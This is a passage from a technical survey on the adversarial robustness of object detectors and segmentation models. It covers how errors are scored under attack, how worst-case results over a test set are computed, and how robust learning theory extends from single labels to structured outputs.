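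A displaced box that fails also counts as two errors, a false alarm and a missed object. The difference between sizes remains under stricter scores. The COCO benchmark averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the large box in the example passes nine of them while the small one passes none.

The boundaries between these failures are not sharp. If the small box shifts by 17 pixels, its IoU is 0.08, and *TIDE* would record a false alarm and a missed object instead of the one displaced box it recorded before. Under the vanishing rate of Chow and colleagues, with an IoU threshold of 0.5, the object already counts as vanished after a shift of 7 pixels.

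The kind of failure also doesn't reveal which part of the detector the attacker targeted. When Li and colleagues attacked only the classification loss, the attacks mainly caused missed objects and false alarms on the background, rather than wrong labels. This makes sense because "background" is itself one of the classes, so a wrong class can delete an object or create one. Similarly, *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that among ordinary errors, those that *TIDE* records as localisation errors mostly come from failures in the classification part of the detector.

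The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking, so calling one detector more robust than another has no clear meaning without specifying which failures matter. Lébé and colleagues compared two adversarially trained versions of the SSD detector, one of them with added limits on how strongly its layers can amplify a change in the input. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, the plain version had the higher AP50 when the attacker targeted the classification loss, 16.8% against 13.2%. Under the mislabelling attack, the constrained version had the higher AP50, 53.7% against 38.4%. The constrained version leads by 31.7% to 28.2% when averaged over all six attacks, but trails by 13.2% to 15.1% when each detector is judged by its single worst attack.

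### Three scores for a pixel map

Unlike a detector, a segmentation model can't return too many or too few answers, so what remains open is how to add up the errors. The simplest score is pixel accuracy. For an image of $w$ by $h$ pixels, with predicted labels $m_{ij}$ and true labels $y_{ij}$, it is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{wh} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}(m_{ij} = y_{ij})$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. According to Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set are background. A model that labels everything as background would therefore have 74% pixel accuracy without recognising a single object.

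Mean IoU is meant to correct for this by giving each class the same weight. On the same data, the model that sees only background would have an IoU of 0.74 for the background and zero for the other 20 classes, which gives a mean of 3.5%. But there are two ways to take the mean over a test set, and papers often don't say which they used. Let $TP_{s,n}$, $FP_{s,n}$ and $FN_{s,n}$ be the true positives, false positives and false negatives of class $s$ in image $n$, for $C$ classes and $N$ images. Class-wise mIoU, the usual version, adds up the pixels from all images before dividing:

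$$\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{s=1}^{C} \frac{\sum_n TP_{s,n}}{\sum_n \left(TP_{s,n} + FP_{s,n} + FN_{s,n}\right)}$$

Image-wise mIoU divides within each image and then averages:

$$\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{NC} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{s=1}^{C} \frac{TP_{s,n}}{TP_{s,n} + FP_{s,n} + FN_{s,n}}$$

A small example shows how far apart the scores can be. Two images of 10,000 pixels each contain one bird and are otherwise background. The bird covers 4,000 pixels in one image and 100 in the other. The model labels every pixel correctly until an attacker makes it relabel one of the birds as background.

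| The attack erases | Pixel accuracy (%) | Class-wise mIoU (%) | Image-wise mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the small bird | 99.5 | 98.5 | 74.8 |
| Only the large bird | 80.0 | 41.2 | 65.0 |

When the small bird disappears from the output, the model still labels 4,000 of the 4,100 bird pixels correctly. The class-wise IoU is 97.6% for birds and 99.4% for the background, with a mean of 98.5%. If each image is scored separately, the image with the large bird scores 100%. The image with the small bird scores 0% for the bird and 99% for the background, an average of 49.5%, so the mean of the two images is 74.8%.

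An attacker can remove the only object from half of the images and lower the model's class-wise mIoU by 1.5 points. Halmosi and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models, some of which still segmented large objects under attack but missed small ones. They recommend reporting image-wise mIoU alongside the usual scores and examining its distribution across images.

Image-wise mIoU also has faults, because most images contain only a few of the classes. For a class that appears in neither the true map nor the prediction, the formula divides zero by zero, so the evaluator has to leave the class out or assign it a value. With the 21 classes of PASCAL VOC, counting absent classes as perfect would raise the attacked image in the example from 49.5% to 95.2%. Leaving them out avoids this but makes the score very sensitive to stray pixels. If the model labels a bird and its background almost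 perfectly but labels a single pixel "cow", that adds a third class with an IoU of zero, and the image's score drops from nearly 100% to about 67%.

Evaluators also have to decide whether background pixels count. Many leave them out in both training and testing. Croce and colleagues object that this is unrealistic under attack, because nobody can make an attacker change only object pixels. If the score ignores pixels whose true label is background, an attacker can make the model label part of an empty sky as a bird without lowering the score, which is the pixel-map version of fabrication.

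However, including the background can make a weak model look better. In tests by Halmosi and colleagues, one adversarially trained model had 46.15% pixel accuracy under attack with the background included, but only 9.06% on object pixels. It makes sense to count all pixels when running the attack and to report both figures.

### The worst case over a test set

For a classifier, the worst case over several attacks is easy to find. The result for one image doesn't depend on any other, so the evaluator can keep the most damaging attack for each image and average the results. The same method works for pixel accuracy, but not for AP or class-wise mIoU, because neither is an average over images.

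To compute AP for one class, evaluators collect the detector's boxes from all the test images and sort them by confidence. Going down the list, they track precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. Then

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} P(r)$$

where $R$ is a set of equally spaced recall levels and $P(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$. How much a false box costs therefore depends on where it lands among the boxes from other images.

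Suppose two images contain one dog each, and the detector finds them with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6. An attack on the first image adds a false dog detection with a confidence of 0.7. AP for that image alone stays at 1, because the true box still ranks first. In the combined list for both images, the false box ranks above the second dog, and AP falls from 1 to about 0.83. If the detector had been 0.75 confident about the second dog, the false box would have ranked last and AP would have stayed at 1.

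Class-wise mIoU has a similar problem, since the choice of attack for one image changes the top and bottom of a fraction that all images share. Take an image with a bird of 100 pixels and two possible attacks. One erases 40 of the bird's pixels, and the other leaves the bird alone but adds 100 false bird pixels. A second image also has a bird of 100 pixels. If the model still labels that one correctly, the erasing attack gives an IoU for birds of 160/200, or 80%, and the adding attack gives 200/300, or 67%, so adding does more damage. If an attack has already wiped out the second bird, the results are 60/200, or 30%, and 100/300, or 33%, and now erasing does more. (In images of 10,000 pixels, including the background class would not change either ranking.)

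Finding the true worst case would therefore mean trying every combination of attacks across the images. With three attacks and 1,000 images, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 478 digits.

Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead. They start by assigning every image the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole test set. Then they go through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack if that lowers the overall score. They repeat this until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes five to ten rounds. Once they have counted the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each image and attack, the search takes almost no extra computing time. Switching two images at once might still lower the score when no single switch does, so the result can be higher than the true worst case, even for the attacks in the set.

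The attacks themselves meet the same obstacle. An attacker works on one image at a time and so can't directly minimise a score that depends on all of them. Croce and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. Let $N_s = TP_s + FN_s$ be the number of pixels in the test set that truly belong to class $s$. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so

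$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s} \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s} = \mathrm{Acc}_s$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_s$ is the share of the class's pixels that the model labels correctly. Averaging over the classes gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{class}} \le \frac{1}{C} \sum_{s=1}^{C} \mathrm{Acc}_s = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{s=1}^{C} \frac{TP_{s,n}}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side, called class-balanced accuracy, is an upper bound on mIoU. It is a sum over images, so the attacker can lower each image's contribution separately. To do this, the attacker runs an ordinary attack that weights each pixel by $1/N_s$. Croce and colleagues estimate these weights from the training images so that the attack uses no information from the test set.

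In the example with the two birds, a bird pixel would weigh almost four times as much as a background pixel. When only the small bird disappears, the bound is 98.8%, close to the actual mIoU of 98.5%. When the large bird disappears, the bound is looser, at 51.2% compared with 41.2%, because it does not count the 4,000 false background pixels. The weighting corrects for rare classes but not for small objects. A pixel of the small bird weighs as much as a pixel of the large one, so an attacker who follows this bound still gains 40 times as much by erasing the large bird as by erasing the small one.

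Class weights change what an attack achieves. On one robust PASCAL VOC model, at 8/255, an attack without the weights reduced pixel accuracy to 74.0% and mIoU to 40.6%. With them, pixel accuracy stayed higher, at 77.4%, but mIoU fell further, to 38.4%. Combining three attacks through the greedy search reduced mIoU to 34.6%. A model's score under a single attack can therefore be several points too high, even if the attack was designed to lower that score.

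Researchers could run the same greedy search on AP, but they would have to sort the boxes again for each check. Both Li and colleagues and Lébé and colleagues instead report a separate AP50 for each attack. For one robust Faster R-CNN, Li and colleagues report 25.5% when the attacker targets the class labels and 40.5% when the attacker targets the box positions. An attacker who could pick the more damaging attack for each image would probably push AP50 below 25.5%. Image-wise mIoU avoids this problem because the evaluator can take the worst attack for each image.

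### Every part, most parts or the parts that matter

Behind these scores are different ideas of what it means for a structured output to be robust. Suppose the correct output has $K$ parts, and let $r_k(\delta)$ be 1 if the model gets part $k$ right under the perturbation δ and 0 if it doesn't. For a detector, the absence of false boxes has to count as a part as well. With δ ranging over the whole budget, three definitions are

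$$R_{\text{all}} = \min_\delta \min_{k} r_k(\delta), \qquad R_{\text{most}} = \min_\delta \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} r_k(\delta), \qquad R_{M} = \min_\delta \min_{k \in M} r_k(\delta)$$

where $M$ is the set of parts that matter for some purpose. For a classifier, $K$ is 1 and all three are the same number.

For larger outputs, different definitions of failure can lead to opposite conclusions about which model is more robust. For example, two models might label every pixel of a two-million-pixel road scene in which a distant pedestrian covers 2,000 pixels. The worst an attack within the budget can do to model A is erase the pedestrian. Against model B, an attacker can mislabel 60,000 pixels along the boundary between road and pavement but can't affect the pedestrian. If every pixel must be right, both models fail. If most pixels must be right, A is more robust, with 99.9% correct compared with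 97% for B. If only the pedestrian matters, B is robust and A is not.

Requiring every part to be right is the closest match to robust accuracy for classifiers, and it counts small but serious errors as failures. For pixel maps it is too strict to be useful. The ordinary segmentation models that Halmosi and colleagues tested mislabel about 7 to 8% of pixels on clean images, so nearly every image would fail without an attack. If only the pixels that the model labels correctly on the clean image counted, one changed pixel label at the edge of an object would still fail the whole image. The definition is more practical for boxes, because there are fewer parts and the IoU threshold allows some movement. Proofs of robustness also need to allow some movement. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, certified boxes by first recasting detection as the prediction of numbers.

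Under the second definition, most parts of the output must be right. Pixel accuracy measures this, and mIoU is a variant with different weights. This definition gives a graded score that researchers can compare across models, but someone has to choose the weights, and area, which pixel accuracy uses, is a poor guide to importance. Some attacks turn the score into a yes-or-no test by looking for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of the pixels wrong, so a model that gets 98% wrong still passes.

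Counting only the parts that matter comes closest to measuring the harm an attack could do. *TIDE* gives the example of a tumour detector, which must report the tumour, though a person can correct the position of the box by hand. AP50 counts a box with an IoU of 0.4 around a real tumour as both a miss and a false alarm, even though a doctor would find it useful. For an aircraft that uses a detected runway to line up for landing, the priorities could be reversed, since a misplaced box might do more harm than no box. But $M$ differs from one use to the next, so no general leaderboard can be built on it.

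A further choice is easy to overlook. In $R_{\text{most}}$, a single perturbation has to damage all the parts at once. An evaluator could also ask of each part separately whether any perturbation breaks it, and then take the average:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \min_\delta r_k(\delta) \;\le\; \min_\delta \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} r_k(\delta)$$

If an attacker can erase either of two pedestrians but never both in the same image, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.5. The lower figure matters to someone who has to rely on a particular pedestrian being detected, because the attacker can choose which one to erase. The higher figure describes how much of the scene survives any one attack, which is what the usual tests of segmentation models estimate.

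## Robust learning theory for one label, and whether it extends to structured outputs

The best-known theorems about adversarial robustness concern models that return a single label. They address how much accuracy a model must give up to be robust, how many training examples robustness requires, and whether a model that is both accurate and robust exists. If they also held for bounding boxes and pixel maps, they might explain part of why detection and segmentation models are less robust than classifiers. But the proofs use the single-label assumption at different steps, so some extend to structured outputs much more easily than others.

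### Natural error and boundary error

The TRADES loss comes from a simple identity. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, consider a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, that computes a score and returns its sign. The natural error is the probability that it gets an unattacked image wrong. The robust error is the probability that it gets an image wrong under some perturbation in the budget. Then

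$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

where the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the probability that the classifier labels an image correctly but has a decision boundary within ε of it. An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards the robust error, since the attacker can simply leave it alone. If the classifier gets the image right, the attacker has to move it to the boundary or beyond, which is possible only if the boundary is within reach. No image falls into both groups, so the two probabilities add up.

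Reducing one error can increase the other. In a toy example from the same paper, each image is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates on successive intervals of length ε. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has no boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%. The TRADES loss replaces the two terms with smooth upper bounds that a training algorithm can minimise.

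The identity also holds for a pixel map if the whole map is treated as one label that is correct only when every pixel is right. But this version is of little use because segmentation models rarely get every pixel right, even without an attack. Nearly every image would count as a natural error, so the boundary error would be close to zero even for a very vulnerable model.

If a partly correct output earns partial credit, the second term changes. For one image, let $N$ be the share of pixels that the model gets wrong without an attack, $B(\delta)$ the share that a perturbation δ breaks, and $F(\delta)$ the share that it happens to fix. The worst error on that image is

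$$N + \max_{\delta} \big[ B(\delta) - F(\delta) \big]$$

Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 pixels, and the most damaging perturbation makes 30 others wrong and corrects 4. The error is then 36%. If 50 of the 90 correct pixels are vulnerable when an attacker targets them one at a time, adding natural and boundary error pixel by pixel gives 60%. This is a valid upper bound, but the attacker would need different perturbations for different pixels to reach it.

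The TRADES loss extends to structured outputs better than the identity does. If a map has two classes, such as road and everything else, and the penalty is at least 1 for every pixel whose label changes under attack, then the average penalty over the map is at least $B(\delta)$. Training against the single perturbation that maximises this average therefore limits how much any one perturbation can reduce pixel accuracy. The bound doesn't cover class-wise mIoU or AP, because they are not averages over pixels or boxes.

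### When accuracy depends on fragile features

The identity leaves open whether both errors can be small at once. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where they can't. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of each example equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. The attacker's budget is too small to change the sign of this feature. The other $d$ features are independent random numbers with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. Each of them alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\eta$ is $3/\sqrt{d}$, the average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

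An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that these features look exactly like those of the other class. For this attacker, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a standard error of $e$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, e$$

With $p = 0.95$ and a standard error of 1%, this is 0.95/0.05 × 0.01, or 19%.

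The number follows from counting 10,000 examples. In 500 of them, the first feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones. A classifier with 1% error makes 100 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 400 of these conflicts. The attack makes the weak features wrong in the other 9,500 examples, where the first feature is correct, so these become conflicts too. The classifier can't distinguish them from natural conflicts, so it still follows the weak features at least four times out of five and gets at most 1,900 examples right. In the original 500, every feature now points to the wrong label. The classifier could get some of these right only by making mistakes on ordinary examples, and it would lose more correct answers than it gained.

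A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. The choice between 99% and 95% clean accuracy remains even with unlimited training data.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to this example. In the case it considers, the first feature is already wrong and the attacker reverses the weak one, so all the features point to the other class. It argues that the result is not a proper adversarial example under the paper's definition. Most of the attacked examples in the original task have a similar problem, because the weak features together are better evidence than the first one, and after the attack they favour the other class. Tsipras and colleagues still treat the original label as correct. Researchers do the same when they test image classifiers, on the assumption that a small perturbation doesn't change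 what a person sees.

The argument also works for several labels at once. Suppose a picture contains several objects, each with its own robust feature and its own weak features in a separate region. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can reverse the weak features of all the objects together, and the 19% bound holds for the average object. (An ℓ2 budget would have to be shared among the objects, so the attacker might not be able to reverse them all.)

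Robustness lowers clean accuracy much more when an output counts as correct only if every object is right. With 20 independent objects, a model that is 99% accurate on each gets all of them right in 82% of pictures. A robust model that is 95% accurate on each does so in only 36%.

The argument fails for an attack on several objects at once if the model's predictions for those objects depend on the same features. Reversing a patch of background might mislead the model about one object but make its answer about another harder to change. The bound still applies to an attacker who targets one of the objects, but it may not apply to an attacker who wants the model to get both wrong.

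### How many examples robustness takes

In practice, training data is limited. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples a learner needs with and without an attacker. In their main model, an example with label $y$ is a vector of $d$ numbers,

$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

where θ is unknown to the learner and has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation σ of up to $c\,d^{1/4}$, where $c$ is a small constant. For large $d$, the noise in any one entry can be much larger than the signal.

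A single labelled example is still enough to classify new ones with at most 1% error. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. In the classifier's weighted sum for a new example, the signal adds up over all entries to about $d$. The random errors partly cancel and add up to only about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, which is at most $c^2 d$, so the signal is much larger than the errors when $c$ is small.

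An attacker's changes don't cancel. As in the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues about linear models, the attacker can move every entry in the harmful direction and shift the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. If the learner averages $n$ examples, the noise left in each weight is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. While this noise dominates the weights, the attacker can shift the sum by about $\varepsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To keep that below the signal $d$, the learner needs

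$$n > \varepsilon^2 \sigma^2 \approx c^2\, \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging succeeds with a number of examples of this order, for budgets up to 1/4. They also prove that no learning method can succeed with far fewer, since any classifier learned from fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples is wrong nearly half the time under attack.

The proof assumes θ is drawn at random. After $n$ examples, the most anyone can know about θ is a best estimate with some uncertainty around it. If every entry of the estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of one class and add it to examples of the other. Anyone who has seen only the training data then can't tell the two classes apart.

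Some kinds of data don't require these extra examples. In a second model, every entry is either +1 or −1, and the classes differ in how often each value occurs. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. On real images, Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, which are almost purely black and white. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. There, an adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. The later gains from extra photographs and generated images are consistent with a shortage of data.

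These numbers are hard to apply to segmentation because an image no longer corresponds to one training example. If each pixel's surroundings were independent and the model used the same weights everywhere, a full-resolution Cityscapes image would count as two million examples, and robust segmentation might need fewer images than robust classification. If all the pixels carried the same information, the image would count as one example. Real images fall somewhere in between because neighbouring pixels have nearly the same surroundings, and the Gaussian model doesn't provide a way to calculate the effective number of examples.

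The lower bound is easier to extend to structured outputs. If one part of the output depends on an unknown vector θ, and the labels of the other parts carry no information about θ, learning that part robustly takes as many images as in the single-label case.

Detectors and segmentation models might also need more examples because they often work on larger images than classifiers. A full-resolution Cityscapes image has about 42 times as many colour values as a 224 by 224 image, so the number of examples required by the formula, which grows with $\sqrt{d}$, would be about 6.5 times as large. But the formula assumes that every added value has independent noise and a signal of the same strength, which is not true of a higher-resolution photograph of the same scene.

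### Well-separated classes and faint objects

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image data doesn't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They call data *r*-separated if any two images with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, in the same norm that limits the attacker. An attacker who can change each image by less than $r$ then can't turn a cat image and a dog image into the same image.

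If any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that labels every possible image correctly, even after a change smaller than $r$. It measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible image of each class and returns the closest class. An unaltered image of a cat has distance 0 to the class "cat" and at least $2r$ to every other class. After a change smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from "cat" and more than $r$ from the others, so the label stays the same.

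Yang and colleagues tested whether real data meets this condition by searching four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The distances below are in the ℓ∞ norm, with colour values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
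| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are more than twice the budget, excluding a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures. Tsipras and colleagues' task does not meet this condition because the random features of the two classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues therefore blame the training methods for the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was almost 50 percentage points less accurate on attacked test images than on attacked training images. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On images of house numbers, it raised a TRADES network's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%, and its accuracy on clean images from 91.85% to 94.10%.

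The theorem shows only that a robust classifier exists. Building the proof's classifier would require knowing every possible image of each class, and a finite dataset can't rule out images from two classes that are closer together than any such pair it contains. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) agrees that the trade-off seen in practice does not come from inconsistencies like those in Tsipras and colleagues' example, but it does not accept the further claim that a neural network can represent the true boundary.

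For boxes and pixel maps, separation can fail. Two photographs might show the same stretch of grey road, with a brightness of 100, and be identical except that the second contains a distant pedestrian, who covers 20 by 20 pixels with a brightness of 112. The correct output is an empty list for the first photograph and a list with one box for the second. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can brighten the empty patch by 6 steps or darken the pedestrian by 6, and both attacks produce the same image, with a patch brightness of 106. The model returns one output for that image, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two scenes, however much data it has and however it is trained.

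In general, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the scenes with and without the object, and let $c$ be the largest difference between them in any colour value. If

$$\|x_A - x_B\|_\infty = c \le 2\varepsilon$$

then the image halfway between them, $(x_A + x_B)/2$, is within ε of both. At 8/255, this applies to objects that differ from their background by up to 16 brightness steps. A classifier that labels both scenes "street" has no such problem, because its correct answer is the same for both.

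If the contrast is between ε and 2ε, a model can still be right about both clean photographs, detecting a pedestrian at brightness 112 and none at 100, but it can be robust on only one of them. If the contrast is at most ε, robustness also unavoidably reduces clean accuracy. For example, an attacker can make the empty road identical to a scene containing a pedestrian with a brightness of 106, so a model that is robust on the empty road has to miss that pedestrian even when nobody attacks.

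Under an ℓ∞ budget, an object's vulnerability depends only on its contrast with the background, but under an ℓ2 budget, smaller objects are more vulnerable. If every colour value of a square object with sides of $s$ pixels differs from the background by $c$, the scenes with and without the object are $c\,s\sqrt{3}$ apart in ℓ2 distance. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 2, an attacker can turn both scenes into the same image whenever this distance is at most 4. This is possible at contrasts up to about 29/255 for an object 20 pixels wide, but only up to about 3/255 for one 200 pixels wide.

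Segmentation models face the same difficulty at blurred edges. Suppose the brightness rises evenly from 100 to 200 over ten pixels at the edge of a plain grey object. Moving the edge by one pixel changes no pixel's value by more than 10. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can therefore turn the original scene and the shifted one into the same image, even though some pixels at the edge have different correct labels in the two scenes.

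Small objects hardly affect pixel accuracy, but AP50 counts them as much as any other object. This pedestrian would cover only 0.02% of a full-resolution Cityscapes image.

The example doesn't show how common such objects are. The exact argument requires every colour value of the object to be within 2ε of the background it covers. If the pedestrian wears one white shoe, a robust model could in principle rely on it.

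A search for nearest pairs, like the one Yang and colleagues ran, would probably not settle the question. Two images are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if even one pixel differs strongly, so unrelated street scenes would look well separated. A proper test would compare the same scene with and without the object, for example in frames from a fixed camera.

### What a learner can find from examples

Even if a robust model exists, a learner may not be able to find it from a limited number of examples. Theorists often study this question using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner starts with a class of possible functions, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. The class is PAC learnable if, for any tolerance τ, some finite number of examples is enough for the learner to come within τ of the best function's error with high probability, whatever the distribution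 of the data.

For functions with two labels, this is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the functions can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three points in every way if the points are not in a row, but can't do this for any four points.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, whatever perturbations the attacker may use. But the usual method, which chooses the function in the class with the fewest training errors, can fail. It normally works because, with enough examples, training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once. Attias and Hanneke (2022) explain in *Adversarially Robust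 PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* that this no longer holds for errors under attack. For some classes, no learner that returns a function from the class can succeed.

The learner that succeeds is "improper", meaning it may return a function from outside the class. It fits each of several functions to withstand attacks on a small subset of the training data, then combines them. A small part of the training set is enough to reconstruct the combined function, which limits how much it can overfit.

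The number of examples this takes is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) claims that the number grows only linearly with the VC dimension for bagging, which trains functions on random samples of the data and combines their answers.

Attias and Hanneke extend the theory from labels to numbers between 0 and 1. They define the error on an example as the largest gap an attack can cause between the prediction and the true value. They replace the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can place above or below chosen levels in every combination, by at least a set margin. If this dimension is finite for every margin, the class is robustly learnable.

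When a classifier gets particular examples wrong, a learner can give those examples more weight in the next round. But a function that predicts numbers may be slightly wrong on every example, in which case changing the weights has no effect. Attias and Hanneke avoid this problem by tolerating a different error for each example, and their more efficient method predicts with the median of many functions.

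Box coordinates are numbers too, so the theorem covers a small part of detection. In a second version of the problem, a prediction counts as wrong only if an attack can push it at least a set distance from the truth, which resembles AP50's tolerance for some displacement. For a detector that returns exactly one box per image, a learner could treat the four edges as separate problems and allow each a quarter of the permitted failure rate. All four edges would then be within the tolerance on all but the permitted share of images. If no edge is off by more than 14% of the true box's width or height, the IoU is at least 0.72², or about 0.52, and the box counts as correct under AP50.

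The same step works for any fixed number of parts, including a pixel map with two classes, but it divides the permitted failure rate among the parts. In a map of two million pixels, each pixel may fail only one two-millionth as often as the whole map, and the number of examples the theorem requires grows at least in proportion to the number of pixels.

This reduction also assumes that the class contains functions that get every part right under every attack in the budget. That assumption fails for some scenes because of faint objects. Without it, the learner can still get a near-optimal result on each part against the worst perturbation for that part. But this doesn't guarantee a near-optimal result against a single perturbation of the whole image, and tests of segmentation models try to measure performance against a single perturbation.

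The reduction fails earlier for a real detector. The number of boxes varies, and evaluators must first match predicted boxes with true ones, so the learner has no fixed list of coordinates to handle one by one. The theorems of Montasser and colleagues and of Attias and Hanneke cover functions with a single output and give no guarantee for a list of boxes.

### Many outputs as an obstacle for the attacker

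Having many outputs might also help the defender, because a single perturbation has to fool them all. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, turned this idea into a theorem. They take the average loss over $M$ outputs and consider very small perturbations, for which the damage is proportional to the length of the gradient. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for output $i$. If these gradients are independent, average to zero and have the same typical length σ, then

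$$\mathbb{E}\left\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i \right\|_2^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

When a model has $M$ independent outputs, the gradients of their losses point in different directions and partly cancel, so the attacker's effect on the average loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$. With 100 outputs, the effect is a tenth as large as with one. Mao and colleagues treat every pixel of a segmentation map as an output and conclude that segmentation is inherently more robust than classification.

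But the outputs of a real model are not independent. If any two gradients have an average correlation of ρ, the more general version of the theorem gives a vulnerability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ as the number of outputs grows. With a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 0.33 for 100 outputs and 0.32 for two million, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first hundred.

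Mao and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they attacked randomly chosen sets of output pixels in a Cityscapes model. As they added pixels, the gradient shrank and the model kept more of its accuracy, but these gains were smaller when the chosen pixels were closer together.

The theorem concerns the average damage over all outputs. An attacker who only wants to erase one pedestrian can follow the gradient for that pedestrian alone, without gradients from other outputs cancelling it. If every output has to be right, each additional output gives the attacker another target. The attacker is limited when the goal is average damage, and collective certificates use this limit to prove stronger guarantees for whole outputs. But the limit is far too weak to protect an ordinary model. In one test by Mao and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD at about 4/255 reduced the mIoU of a Cityscapes model from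 48.58% to 10.15%, even though its output map had more than 230,000 pixels.

They also claim that training a model on several tasks makes it more robust even when the attacker targets only one of them. They trained 110 models on pairs of tasks, such as segmentation and depth estimation, and compared each with a model trained on the main task alone. Under attack, 90 of the 110 did better, and the average relative improvement over all 110 was about 10%. On Cityscapes, adding image reconstruction as a second task raised mIoU under attack from 10.15% to 11.22%. When they combined adversarial training with depth estimation, mIoU under their strongest attack rose from 17.05% to 19.45%.

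Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study with 935 combinations of eleven tasks and a wider range of attacks. They confirmed the earlier result under ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, adding tasks did not reliably improve robustness, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. With two larger networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than the matching single-task models when the attacker targeted one task.

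Ghamizi and colleagues point out that the theorem was proved only for ℓ2 attacks. The norm alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Mao and colleagues also used ℓ∞ attacks in their experiments, and averaging many independent gradients would shrink the gradient by about the same factor in the norm that matters for ℓ∞ attacks. The size of the perturbation budget may matter more. The theorem holds for very small perturbations. The earlier tests of attacks on a single task used a budget of about 4/255, and Ghamizi and colleagues found that the benefit became unreliable above that size.

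They propose that the choice of tasks matters more than the number. Adding a task that is easy to attack can make the whole model more vulnerable, while a well-chosen task can help. Giving vulnerable tasks less weight greatly improved robustness against plain PGD, but the benefit disappeared under Auto-PGD and under an attack that adapts to the task weights, a pattern typical of gradient masking.

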